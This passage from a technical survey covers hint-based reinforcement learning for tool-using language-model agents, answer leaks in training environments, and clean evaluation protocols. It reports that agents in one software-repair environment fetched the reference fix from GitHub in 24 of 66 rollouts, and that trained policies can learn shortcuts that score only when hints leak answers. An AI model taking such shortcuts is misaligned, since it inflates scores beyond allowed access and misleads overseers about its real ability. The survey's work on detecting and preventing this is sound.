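Canedo and Chethan also found two accidental leaks. In an early version of the recipe experiment, diagnoses worked about as well as explicit fixes because the diagnoses had brand names and exact amounts in them. Removing those details widened the gap between diagnoses and fixes less than expected. Canedo and Chethan then found that the prompts contained success criteria written for the experimenters, including an instruction to replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream.

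After both repairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 60.0% of attempts with diagnoses and 96.7% with fixes. The leaks had hidden this large difference by raising the baseline. They could do the same in a training comparison if the matched baseline received the leaked answers too.

Such leaks are common. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments and audited the rollouts during training. It found that 60 of the environments returned some form of the reference to the model, most often through feedback text, metadata attached to a tool result, or error messages meant to help the agent retry. One programming environment returned the name and result of each hidden test after every failed submission.

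Their remedy, which is stricter than SEAL's rule, now limits feedback to correctness, scores and counts. Even this reveals a little, because the number of tests passed out of 100 can take 101 values, so each submission could reveal up to 6.7 bits of information.

Even when the feedback contains no answers, the agent may find the solution elsewhere. In OpenSWE, a set of software-repair tasks, the repository's history originally contained the later commit with the fix. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, the agent downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 rollouts in one audit. Those rollouts scored 0.58 on average, while the rest averaged 0.05. If the agent has the same access during testing, this habit will also raise its test score, even on entirely new tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) therefore isolates the agent from the repository's history and the network in the same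 way during training and evaluation.

Developers can catch some leaks by searching for known answers. Canedo and Chethan's script collects the correct values from the validator, adds likely paraphrases, and scans every task field shown to the model. *Feedback Friction* (2025) masks answers in feedback from a model that was given the solution, and for trivia questions it also filters out other names for the same answer. *Vestrum* (2026) searches an agent's harness, the software around the model, for names, paths and constants from its development tasks. It also uses a language-model reviewer, which can catch leaks that an exact search would miss.

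### Testing feedback with a trivial solver

A more general test is to give the feedback or metadata to a solver that is too simple to do the task and see how well it scores. Sagtani and Garg (2026) report an example in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their benchmark, gpu-train-debug, has 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model must diagnose faults in AI training jobs from configuration files and logs. In an early version, metadata in the prompt leaked the answers, and a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000. With the leak fixed, the same rule scored 0.296, while the language model GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.676.

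An agent trained on the early version could have learned the keyword rule instead of how to diagnose faults. New test tasks would not have exposed this if their prompts carried the same metadata, because the rule would have worked on them too.

The repaired score is above zero partly because the benchmark gives partial credit. An untrained Qwen2.5-3B did about as well, scoring 0.309 on the hard tasks. Some environments give trivial solvers even more credit when no answers leak. In one, where the task is to write an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, Zarov and colleagues found that printing "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score.

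A high score from a trivial solver therefore doesn't prove that the feedback leaks answers. The solver should run once with the feedback and once without it, and the difference in score estimates the leak. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with hints for multiple-choice questions about images. Small text models tried to pick the correct answer from the four options, with or without the hint, and never saw the question or the image. Their accuracy with the hint was never significantly higher than their accuracy without it, or than the 25% expected from guessing. A similar test of SEAL could compare its real cues with cues taken at random from other rounds.

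A solver that isn't given the question will miss some leaks, such as a hint to choose the second town the user mentioned. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite prompts and uses a judge model, which is given the question, to measure how predictable the correct answer is before and after the rewrite. The rewriting model is penalized if the rewrite increases predictability too much. Good advice also makes the correct answer more predictable, so the developers have to decide how large an increase counts as a leak.

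Developers can also check the model's behaviour for signs of a leak. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit that removes a metadata field, such as a quality score, or attaches it to the right answer, a wrong answer or every answer. If the model switches to the wrong answer when the field is moved there, it depends on the field, even if it performs well when the field is correct.

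## Training methods that prepare the agent to work without help

Even if no answers leak into the test, a hint can raise an agent's success rate in training without teaching it anything it can use later. A choice between two doors shows how this happens.

### The two doors and the imitation gap

A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A player can open a door straight away, or first look through a window to see where the prize is. A teacher who already knows where it is always opens the correct door without looking through the window.

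A student learns by copying a teacher that knows which of two doors hides the prize, but the student doesn't know this itself. The teacher opens the left door in half of the examples and the right door in the other half, and the student can't see any difference between the two cases. It therefore learns to pick a door at random, and it wins half the time. It could win every time by looking first, but no example shows the teacher looking. More examples would not help, and neither would keeping only the successful ones, since the teacher always succeeds.

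Luca Weihs and colleagues named this problem the "imitation gap" in 2021. They showed that such a student learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over situations that look the same to the student. They addressed this by relying less on imitation and more on reinforcement learning wherever the teacher acts on information the student lacks.

The same thing can happen in the flight task. If a hint contains the codes RMS and SBK, the agent asks for the fare at once. A copy that learns from these rollouts without the hint will also ask at once, but with guessed codes, which are almost never right, whereas a guess between two doors is right half the time. A hint that only advises the agent to look up the codes is much safer, because the rollouts then include the lookup, which the agent can also do without the hint.

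Reinforcement learning with hints in the prompt can fail in a similar way, because it can favour behaviour that works only with the hint. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which training with the hint pushes the agent towards a shortcut that scores 100% with the hint and 0% without it.

### Using hints to find answers, then training without them

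In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO), Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) let the model use a hint to find a correct answer, then train it to produce that answer from the original prompt. The method is for problems with a reference solution, and they tested it mainly on mathematics.

RGPO cuts each reference solution into N segments and trains for N + 1 epochs, or passes through the training set. The hint level g is the number of opening segments that the model may see. It starts at 0 for every problem and changes after each epoch:

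$$g \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(g+1,\,N) & \text{if every unhinted answer was wrong} \\ \max(g-1,\,0) & \text{if at least one was right} \end{cases}$$

With three epochs, the solution has two segments. If the model fails a problem in the first epoch, it gets half the solution as a hint in the second. If its unhinted answers fail again, it gets the whole solution in the third. Only unhinted answers affect the hint level, so succeeding with a hint does not lower it. With four unhinted answers per problem, the level tends to fall once the model's unhinted success rate exceeds about 16%.

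In every epoch, the model first answers the original prompt K times, and GRPO trains on these answers as usual. If the problem has a hint, the model then sees it together with one of its earlier answers and that answer's score, and tries another K_g times. RGPO accepts a hinted answer ỹ only if its reward beats the best unhinted one:

$$r(\tilde{y}) > \max_j r(y_j) + \delta$$

The margin δ is 0 in the experiments. If rewards are 0 or 1, RGPO accepts an answer only when the hinted attempt succeeds and every unhinted attempt has failed, a case where GRPO has nothing to learn from. But the mathematics experiments also give some reward for formatting. In Phan and colleagues' examples, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1, so it would pass the rule if every unhinted answer had scored 0.

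The loss combines the GRPO loss on unhinted answers with a supervised loss on accepted ones:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here x is the original prompt and λ sets the weight of the supervised part. The model wrote ỹ with the hint in its prompt, but the loss raises the probability of ỹ given x alone. Using the hinted prompt in the loss would train the model for a situation that never arises in the test.

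The gain in efficiency can be large. Let p be the chance that an unhinted answer is correct, and s the chance that a hinted answer is correct after all the unhinted ones have failed. The probability of finding at least one correct answer is

$$P_{\text{RGPO}} = 1 - (1-p)^K (1-s)^{K_g} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{plain}} = 1 - (1-p)^{K+K_g}$$

If an unhinted answer is correct with probability p = 0.02 and a hinted answer with probability s = 0.3, RGPO finds at least one correct answer among four of each with probability 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.7⁴ ≈ 78%. Eight unhinted answers would include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%. For the same total number of answers, RGPO is more likely to find a correct one whenever s is greater than p.

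Finding a correct answer is useful only if the model can learn from it. Phan and colleagues examined this in a simulation in which each hard problem requires four difficult decisions, each with one correct option out of 16. The reference solutions are always wrong on three of the eight types of difficult decision, and the full reference also reveals the final answer. The table shows average unaided success over five runs with different random seeds:

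| Training method | Hard training problems | New hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with the full solution always in the prompt | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Plain GRPO plus GRPO on hinted prompts | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| RGPO without the acceptance rule | 18.7% | 12.8% |
| RGPO with the full solution always available | 71.2% | 1.0% |
| RGPO | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Without the acceptance rule, the model also learned the errors in the reference solutions. The row with the full solution always available shows the two-door problem again. The model trained on the original prompts, but it had copied the accepted answers from the hint. It memorized many of the training answers and did no better than chance on new problems. So even when the model trains on correct answers and the original prompts, those answers must also use a method that works without the hint.

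The simulation is somewhat favorable to RGPO because the same few decisions recur across problems. RGPO accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted answers per run, which were enough to start learning. The gain was smaller but still substantial on real mathematics problems. In tests without hints, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on four benchmarks after RGPO and 19.7% after plain GRPO. Phan and colleagues also tested trained models with correct, absent and shuffled hints.

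RGPO can also work without a reference solution. In one type of puzzle, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and a program describes what is wrong with each failed attempt, such as a result that is 12 too low. A model trained with this feedback alone solved 36.67% of the test puzzles, while one trained with worked steps from a solver solved 40.00%. All the scores on this test are multiples of 1/30, so the difference may be a single puzzle. The experiment doesn't include a score for plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

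### Correcting for the hint in the update

RGPO discards hinted failures and treats hinted successes as examples to copy. Agrawal and colleagues use hinted rollouts directly in GRPO and change how much each token counts.

GRPO normally multiplies a token's advantage by a ratio, which is the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Off-Context GRPO puts the original prompt x in the top of this ratio and the hinted prompt g(x) in the bottom:

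$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid g(x),\, y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is everything before it in the response. Suppose the agent would choose a token with probability 0.8 when it sees the hint and 0.1 when it doesn't. The ratio is 0.125, so the token gets an eighth of its usual credit for a success. A token that is about as likely without the hint has a ratio near 1 and keeps almost all of its credit.

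This standard technique is called importance sampling. If the correction applies to whole responses, the update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the success rate without the hint. If that rate is p and the success rate with the hint is q, the average weight is p/q for a success and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for a failure. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.30, successes count on average a fifteenth as much as they would without the correction, and failures count 1.4 times as much.

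The exact correction therefore doesn't make the expected update larger, because the hint makes successes 15 times as common but each one counts for a fifteenth as much. The agent still learns more steadily, from many small updates instead of a rare large one. When p is zero, the exact correction gives successes no weight.

In practice, Agrawal and colleagues correct each token separately, which reduces the weights far less. If a hint makes each of 100 tokens slightly more likely, with a ratio of 0.95 for each, the exact weight for the whole response is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The token-level correction instead weights each token by 95%. This weaker correction lets the agent learn from successes it would almost never reach by itself, but the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies.

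The exact method also needs the hinted agent to try, at least occasionally, every successful behaviour that the unhinted agent could use. If the hinted player never looks through the window, there are no rollouts of it looking to reweight. Longer hints also make the ratios more extreme. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the bound on the ratio's variance grows exponentially with hint length, and they recommend the shortest hint that produces a success.

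They selected 595 problems from the MATH dataset on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times out of 64. Before training, they gave the model the first 20% of the reference solution, then 40%, and so on, and kept the shortest hint that led to at least one success in eight attempts. They compared the result with plain GRPO and with three methods that train on hinted prompts or solution openings without the correction. The scores are averages over three sets of mathematics problems, without hints:

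| Model | Seeds | Plain GRPO | Uncorrected methods | Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 27.8% | 28.4% to 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 23.5% | 22.7% to 24.0% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 17.6% | 16.4% to 17.9% | 19.4% |

About two-thirds of the 7B model's gain over plain GRPO comes from one of the three sets, problems from China's 2023 university entrance exam. On that set, Off-Context GRPO scored 51.6% ± 2.3 (standard deviation across seeds), compared with 44.0% ± 3.2 for plain GRPO and 48.9% ± 2.1 for the best uncorrected method. The advantage over plain GRPO is fairly convincing, but the lead over other hint-based methods is close to the variation between seeds.

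The 3B model solved 6.1% of the hard training problems when trained with the best uncorrected method and 1.3% with Off-Context GRPO, but Off-Context GRPO did better on new problems. The uncorrected method may have taught the model particular solutions, though these results come from a single run.

### One model as both teacher and student

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained agents on tasks closer to BFCL, including τ-Bench, where the agent serves customers by calling tools, and TravelPlanner, where it plans trips. The privileged information came from successful rollouts by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. In their main method, π-Distill, the same weights serve as both the teacher π^T, which sees the privileged information I, and the student π^S, which does not.

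The teacher and student objectives are

$$J_{\text{Teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi^T}\bigl[R(o)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^T \,\|\, \pi^S)$$

$$J_{\text{Student}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi^T}\!\left[\frac{\pi^S(o \mid s)}{\pi^T(o \mid s, I)}\,R(o)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^T \,\|\, \pi^S)$$

Here o is the agent's output, s is what it has seen so far and R is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The coefficient β sets how much a difference costs. Each objective updates only the role in its name and treats the other's probabilities as fixed. The ratio in the student's objective makes the same kind of correction as Off-Context GRPO. The full objective mixes the two:

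$$J = \alpha\, J_{\text{Teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\, J_{\text{Student}}$$

At α = 1, only the teacher trains, and the student improves because the two share weights. At α = 0, only the student trains, on the teacher's rollouts.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the teacher's behaviour within the student's reach, but it helps only partly in the two-door example. Suppose the student looks first in 2% of attempts and otherwise picks a door at random, so it opens the correct door directly 49% of the time. A teacher that always opens the correct door directly has a divergence from the student of −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.71, compared with −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91 for one that always looks first. The penalty therefore discourages the teacher from looking first until the student does so in more than a third of its attempts.

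On-policy self-distillation, the other method, lets the student produce the rollouts and uses the teacher only in the penalty:

$$J_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi^S}\bigl[R(o)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^S \,\|\, \pi^T)$$

The student can now discover the window by itself, but the penalty makes looking less rewarding. If the student looks in half of its attempts and the informed teacher would look in only 1%, each look adds ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 3.9 to the divergence. At β = 0.1 the penalty for each look is 0.39, less than the reward of 1 for success. At β = 0.5 it is 1.96, so looking is no longer worthwhile. A similar effect may partly explain why Su and colleagues' AppWorld agent, which learned to match the word choices of a copy that was given hints, became worse than the untrained model.

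In Penaloza and colleagues' experiments, both methods usually improved the unaided score. The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over three seeds:

| Training method | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Copying DeepSeek's actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 23.5% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% |
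| π-Distill, student only (α = 0) | 40.7% | 31.1% |
| π-Distill, both (α = 0.5) | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, teacher only (α = 1) | 44.1% | 29.7% |

Reinforcement learning alone did not have access to DeepSeek's rollouts, so the fairer comparison for π-Distill is the agent that first copied DeepSeek's actions. The best version of π-Distill beat that agent by 12.8 points on TravelPlanner and 7.6 on τ-Bench.

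DeepSeek had no privileged information when it produced these rollouts, so they include the steps for finding that information. This may explain much of the difference between these rollouts and hints that give only the answer.

### When privileged information helps and when it harms

Penaloza and colleagues gave the teacher DeepSeek's rollouts in one of three forms: the tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, or a summary written by the model in training. They measured how much each form raised the untrained model's score on the training tasks and how far it changed the model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence.

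When only the student trained, small changes in behaviour worked best. On τ-Bench, hints containing only the tool names consistently gave the best results. With these hints, the teacher knows to look something up but must still find the values, as the student will have to. When the hints included the arguments, the teacher could copy a customer's details without asking for them. On TravelPlanner, student-only training did badly with Qwen3-8B when the privileged information lowered the untrained model's score, because the student learned from worse rollouts.

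Training the teacher can fix this, because it can learn to use information that confused it at first. But on τ-Bench, training only the teacher failed in another way when its privileged information was only tool names. Early in training, the teacher's behaviour became almost identical to the student's, which means it had learned to ignore the names. The resulting agent did worse than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Training both roles together was the most reliable choice and came last in only one of 16 comparisons.

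With on-policy self-distillation, by contrast, the most detailed information, tool calls with arguments, usually worked best, even though it changed the model's behaviour more. The exception was Qwen3-8B on τ-Bench, where the change was largest and the result was the worst of the three forms. On seven sets of questions that the agent answers with a search tool, self-distillation improved the larger model, Qwen3-8B, but made the smaller Qwen3-4B considerably worse.

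These patterns come from comparing finished runs. Penaloza and colleagues did not vary the amount of information and the change in behaviour independently, so their separate effects may be hard to tell apart. The measurements on the untrained model are still useful, because a developer can make them before paying for a training run.

### Graded hints in Scaf-GRPO

Another approach is to give as little help as possible and withdraw it as the agent improves. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' *Scaf-GRPO* (2025), the model gets no hints for the first 15% of training. After that, it gets a hint only if all eight of its attempts at a problem fail.

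The hints come in three tiers, which a larger model writes in advance from the reference solution. For the flight task, they might look like this:

| Tier | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The fare tool identifies towns by airport code |
| Planning | Find both codes, then ask for the fare |
| Solution | Call the airport-code tool for Rivermist |

The model receives the four items in each tier one at a time. It tries again after each addition and stops at the first success, so it may try up to 12 versions of the hint. A successful rollout then replaces one of the eight failures, so the group's advantages are no longer all zero.

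Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks to 50.9%, compared with 45.2% for plain GRPO. The wait before the first hint was important:

| Share of training before hints start | Average unaided score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 46.2% |
| 5% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 50.0% |
| 15% | 50.9% |
| 20% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 49.5% |
| 100% (plain GRPO) | 45.2% |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing problems that are too hard for the model from those it fails at first for minor reasons, such as an unfamiliar answer format. Hints on the second kind make the model depend on help it doesn't need. Starting with the most concrete tier also lowered the score, to 48.4%.

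Some skills did carry over to unhinted attempts. In the first 300 training steps, 483 problems went from needing a hint to being solvable without one. Plain GRPO moved 434 problems from complete failure to success in the same period. The gap was much larger with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 2,670 problems with hint training and 1,123 with plain GRPO.

Scaf-GRPO computes the update for a hinted rollout with the hint in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. It therefore trains the model to succeed with the hint and relies on the improvement carrying over to prompts without it, which Agrawal and colleagues warn against. Zhang and colleagues also tried Off-Context GRPO's form of the ratio, with the original prompt in the numerator and the hinted prompt in the denominator. This version scored 47.3%, better than plain GRPO but 3.6 points worse than Scaf-GRPO. Its ratio often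 left the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that GRPO allows, and the algorithm then discards part of the update.

The two groups agree that the corrected ratio beats plain GRPO but disagree about whether it beats training on the hinted prompt. Several differences between their experiments could explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put one hinted success among seven unhinted failures, used written advice as hints, and trained a model specialized in mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues gave every sample in a group the same hint, used the openings of reference solutions as hints, and trained a general model.

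The 3.6-point difference is also weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half of it comes from four problems on two 30-question competition exams. Neither form of the ratio is clearly better on this evidence.

### Turning the help off before training ends

Scaf-GRPO withdraws help problem by problem. A developer can also change the help for all tasks at a set point in training. The Feedback-Enriched Environments method first guides the agent's actions and later switches to richer observations. After the switch, the agent chooses its own actions, as it must in the test. But it may still depend on the richer observations, which a standard benchmark doesn't supply.

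Lu and colleagues' Environment Tuning goes further and removes its hints entirely before training ends. It has four stages:

| Stage | What the agent practises | Improved error messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing valid tool calls in the right format | Not the focus |
| 2 | Tasks from BFCL's Base category | On |
| 3 | All four categories, including missing tools and values | On |
| 4 | All four categories with the original error messages | Off |

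In stage 4, a bad airport code produces the original route error again. An agent that had learned to rely on the clearer message would fail at this stage, and training could correct the habit before the test.

This order also makes unaided practice more productive, because an agent that has improved in the earlier stages produces fewer groups in which every attempt fails. Environment Tuning needs this benefit less than plain GRPO does, because its progress reward gives partial credit to failed attempts.

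With Qwen2.5-7B, the score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose 4.92 points, from 32.00% after stage 3 to 36.92% after stage 4. This is consistent with the agent needing practice without hints, but stage 4 also adds training, which might have raised the score even with the hints left on. Separating the two effects would require training a second agent from the end of stage 3 for the same number of steps with the hints on, then testing both agents without hints.

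## Running the test under the original protocol

Training produces one or more *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the model's weights. An unaided score should depend only on a checkpoint's weights and not on anything else that training added. Developers measure this score by running the checkpoint in the original environment, on tasks it was not trained on, and grading each attempt with the benchmark's verifier.

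### One evaluation from start to finish

Hu and colleagues discard SEAL's wrapper before testing their trained Qwen2.5-7B agent. For each of the 400 evaluation examples, BFCL puts the plain tool schemas in the system prompt and sends the user's first message. The agent calls tools and reads their unmodified results until it replies to the user. BFCL then sends the next scripted message. After the conversation, the verifier checks every turn.

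In the flight task, the trained agent first guesses the same wrong codes as the untrained model and gets the same route error. But it then looks up both towns, finds the fare, and later converts the budget to dollars before storing it. The failed call doesn't count against it, so the example scores 1. Nothing in the prompt or the error message pointed to the lookup, so the habit must come from the agent's weights.

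The agent solved 58 of the 100 examples in Base, 36 in Missing Functions, 34 in Missing Parameters and 33 in Long Context. Its overall score, the mean of the four categories, is 40.25%.

### Keeping the versions of a scenario together

The flight task's identifier in BFCL is "multi_turn_miss_param_150", where 150 is the scenario number. The same trip appears in the other three categories, so an agent that had practised one of those versions could remember the airport codes instead of looking them up.

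A random split by example would cause this problem for most test examples. Suppose the developers randomly pick 100 of the 200 examples in each category for training. Each test example has three other versions, and each has a 1 in 2 chance of being in the training set. The chance that at least one is in it is 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%, so about 350 of the 400 test examples would have a version the agent had trained on.

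Hu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data by scenario, and anyone with the two lists of identifiers can check that no scenario number appears in both.

It is less clear how Lu and colleagues split the data for Environment Tuning. In the first public version of their paper, they report training on 100 examples from each category and testing on the other 400, but they don't explain how they assigned scenarios to the two sets. If they used the same 100 scenario numbers in every category, the split is as clean as SEAL's. If they sampled each category separately, most test examples had another version of the same scenario in the training set.

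Some indirect evidence suggests that this made little difference. Hu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Environment Tuning's published recipe on their own scenario-level split, and it scored 37.00%, close to the original 36.92%. If memorized scenarios had greatly raised the original score, the retrained model should have scored much lower. However, the two groups got different scores for the untrained model, so other differences between their set-ups could have hidden a drop.

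Even a split by scenario leaves some overlap in tools and place names. Rivermist, for example, is also the destination of a road trip in a car-control scenario. A stricter test uses tools that never appeared in training. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, Hu and colleagues' agent averaged 20.79% and plain GRPO averaged 17.19%. This 3.60-point lead is much smaller than the agent's 9.50-point lead on BFCL.

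### What to switch off

Training aids can reach the agent by several routes, and each leaves recognizable text in a complete log:

| Aid | Where the agent sees it | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Schema annotations | Tool descriptions | "[required]" or "Allowed values:" |
| Error hints | After a failed or malformed call | "[Hint]" or "[ToolHint]" |
| Injected guidelines | System prompt | A heading such as "Behavioral guidelines" |
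| Rewritten errors | Tool results | "Invalid airport code[s]" instead of the route error |
| Retrieved skills or memories | Usually the prompt | Advice drawn from earlier rollouts |
| Added tools | List of tools | A tool that the benchmark doesn't supply |

The first three rows come from SEAL, which has a separate switch for each, so a developer could turn off two and forget the third. This could affect results in the Missing Functions category, where a large part of the task is recognizing that no tool fits the request. After a malformed call, one of SEAL's hints gives a list of the available tools and advice to reply in plain text if none of them fits.

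Advice in the system prompt is easier to overlook because every agent needs some system prompt. In the last two stages of Environment Tuning, Lu and colleagues' prompt includes advice to "be resourceful" and, before asking the user for missing information, to consider whether another function could find it. This advice is close to a hint for the flight task. The prompt for the first two stages lacks it, and the paper doesn't specify which prompt the agent had in the test. If the test prompt included the advice, some of the measured gain could come from the prompt. Testing the untrained model with the same prompt would show how much.

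### What to hold fixed

Other settings are not training aids, but they can change the score just as much. Hu and colleagues list these for their BFCL runs:

| Setting | Value | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call format | A JSON object between two tags | A model that is used to another format may produce calls that the software can't read |
| Maximum steps | 20 | More steps give the agent more chances to recover from an error |
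| Prompt length | 8,192 tokens | A shorter limit can cut off information |
| Response length | 4,096 tokens | A shorter limit can cut off reasoning or a call |
| Total length | 16,384 tokens | Long conversations may not fit |
| Temperature | 1.0 in training, 0 in validation | At 0, the model always picks the most likely token |

The test settings don't have to match the training settings. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, allowed 60 turns and 65,536 tokens in training but 150 turns and 131,072 tokens in the test. This was fair to the agents in the study because they all had the same test limits, but it would be unfair to compare their scores with those of an agent tested with only 60 turns.

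Step limits affect results. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 language models on seven agent benchmarks and classified the failures of four of the more advanced ones. GPT-5-mini ran out of steps in 32.4% of its failures and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 24.5%. A higher limit might have turned some of these into successes without any change to the models.

The user also has to stay the same. This is easy in BFCL's multi-turn set because the user's messages follow a script. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, and in the telecom tasks it also operates the customer's phone. In one telecom task, a small agent trained with SEAL succeeds only after the customer agrees to switch off a data-saving mode. A simulated customer that follows instructions more reliably would raise every agent's score. Hu and colleagues' list of settings doesn't name the model that played the customer, so their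 τ²-bench scores are hard to compare with those in other papers.

Finally, the benchmark can change, either because a new version is released or because it relies on live websites. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on BFCL's web-search tasks with the same harness but two sources of pages. The model scored 24.5% on the live web and 59.0% on a saved collection. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked automated access, but the saved collection also made the task easier because Zhu and colleagues had built it from the benchmark's own reference sources. A developer who tests the baseline on live pages and the new agent on saved ones could therefore report a large gain even if the new agent had received no training.

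### What a log needs to contain

Outsiders can't easily verify a paper's claim that the aids were off. For each training run, Hu and colleagues record the random seed, starting checkpoint, code version, settings, state of the wrapper in each round, and final output for every test example. These records help connect a score to a particular checkpoint. But a settings file shows only what the developers specified, and a bug could still leave an aid in place.

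The best evidence that a test followed the original protocol is the exact text the model received, including the full system prompt and every tool result. An outsider can generate the prompt from an unmodified copy of BFCL and compare it with the logged one. To check the tool results, the outsider can start a fresh copy of the simulated world, repeat the agent's logged calls in order, and compare the results with the log. Extra text in the log would suggest that a wrapper was still running.

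If the developers can't publish full prompts, token counts are an easy partial check. SEAL's schema annotations lengthened the average starting prompt from 4,947 to 5,248 tokens, so a log of prompt lengths would reveal them. SEAL's changing recovery guidance would be harder to find this way. In the 72-round run described earlier, it added about 223 tokens to each rollout where it appeared, but it appeared in fewer than 5% of rollouts, so it raised the overall average by only 10 tokens. The log therefore needs counts for each example, not just an average.

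Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) enforce such requirements automatically in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*. Each run must identify its task, model, environment, verifier, random seed and the version of the program that reads the agent's calls. It must also include a complete trace and the verifier's final verdict. The software rejects any run that lacks an essential record and notes the reason. In their main release, 930 rows of results passed and 1,184 did not. The rejected rows include trial runs and software checks that were never intended as evidence.

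Zhong and colleagues also record a *hash* of the prompt template, a short code computed from its text. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so an outsider can confirm that two agents had the same template without seeing it. But both templates may have contained the same hints, so the outsider also needs the hash of the benchmark's own template to check for them. A template's hash doesn't cover messages that a wrapper adds later in the conversation, so the records also include hashes of the individual prompts and observations.

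### Claims about a model and claims about a system

Some developers deliberately leave an aid in place during the test. This is legitimate if they plan to deploy it with the model, but the score then measures the model and the aid together.

Most of Huang and colleagues' results for EnvHarness are of this kind. On SWE-bench Verified, their agent solved 47.67% of the held-out tasks without skills, 49.88% with skills learned in the original environments, and 52.58% with skills learned in EnvHarness's modified environments. The model's weights were the same in all three cases, so deleting the skills would return the agent to 47.67%. The experiment supports the claim that EnvHarness produces better skills, but not that it produces a better model.

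A separate experiment does concern the weights. Huang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO, one in the original environments and one in the modified ones, and tested both on the same held-out tasks:

| Test | Trained in original environments | Trained in modified environments |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar types of task | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| ALFWorld, new types of task | 89.6% | 88.8% |
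| WebShop, success rate | 66.0% | 67.4% |

The evidence for a better model is weaker than the evidence for better skills. Only one of the three differences is large, and on new types of household task, results with the modified environments were slightly worse. With skills, the largest gain on ALFWorld was on new types of task, where the success rate rose from 61.4% to 70.4%.

### The two-by-two table

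Developers can separate the effect of training from the effect of added software by testing the untrained and trained models, each with and without the software. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* provides three of these four scores. Its method, HarnessAdapt-RL, starts with a 9-billion-parameter model in a simple harness that lets it run shell commands. During training, one language model writes a short skill for each assisted task. The skill explains when and why a repair strategy applies, without naming files or code. Another language model improves the harness by adding tools, such as one that restores a file to its original version, and *hooks*, which are automatic messages such as a report of failed tests.

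The skills are a training aid, and the developers remove them for the test. They keep the tools and hooks in the headline result, but they also tested the trained model in the original harness. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Base harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.2% | Not in the main results |
| Trained model | 52.8% | 57.6% |

The left column isolates the effect of changing the weights, a gain of 10.6 points. The bottom row isolates the software's effect on the trained model, a further gain of 4.8 points. The missing score, for the untrained model in the evolved harness, would show whether the software's benefit depends on training. A score of 47.0% would mean the software helps both models equally, while 42.2% would mean it helps only the trained model.

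To judge the training aids, the comparison has to be with plain GRPO instead of the untrained model. The headline gain over plain GRPO, 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, combines better weights with better software. The score in the base harness splits it into two parts:

| Benchmark | Plain GRPO, base harness | HarnessAdapt-RL, base harness | HarnessAdapt-RL, evolved harness | Share of gain that remains in the base harness |
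|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.8% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 51% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 24.7% | 29.6% | 37.3% | 39% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.3% | 35.0% | 39.7% | 27% |

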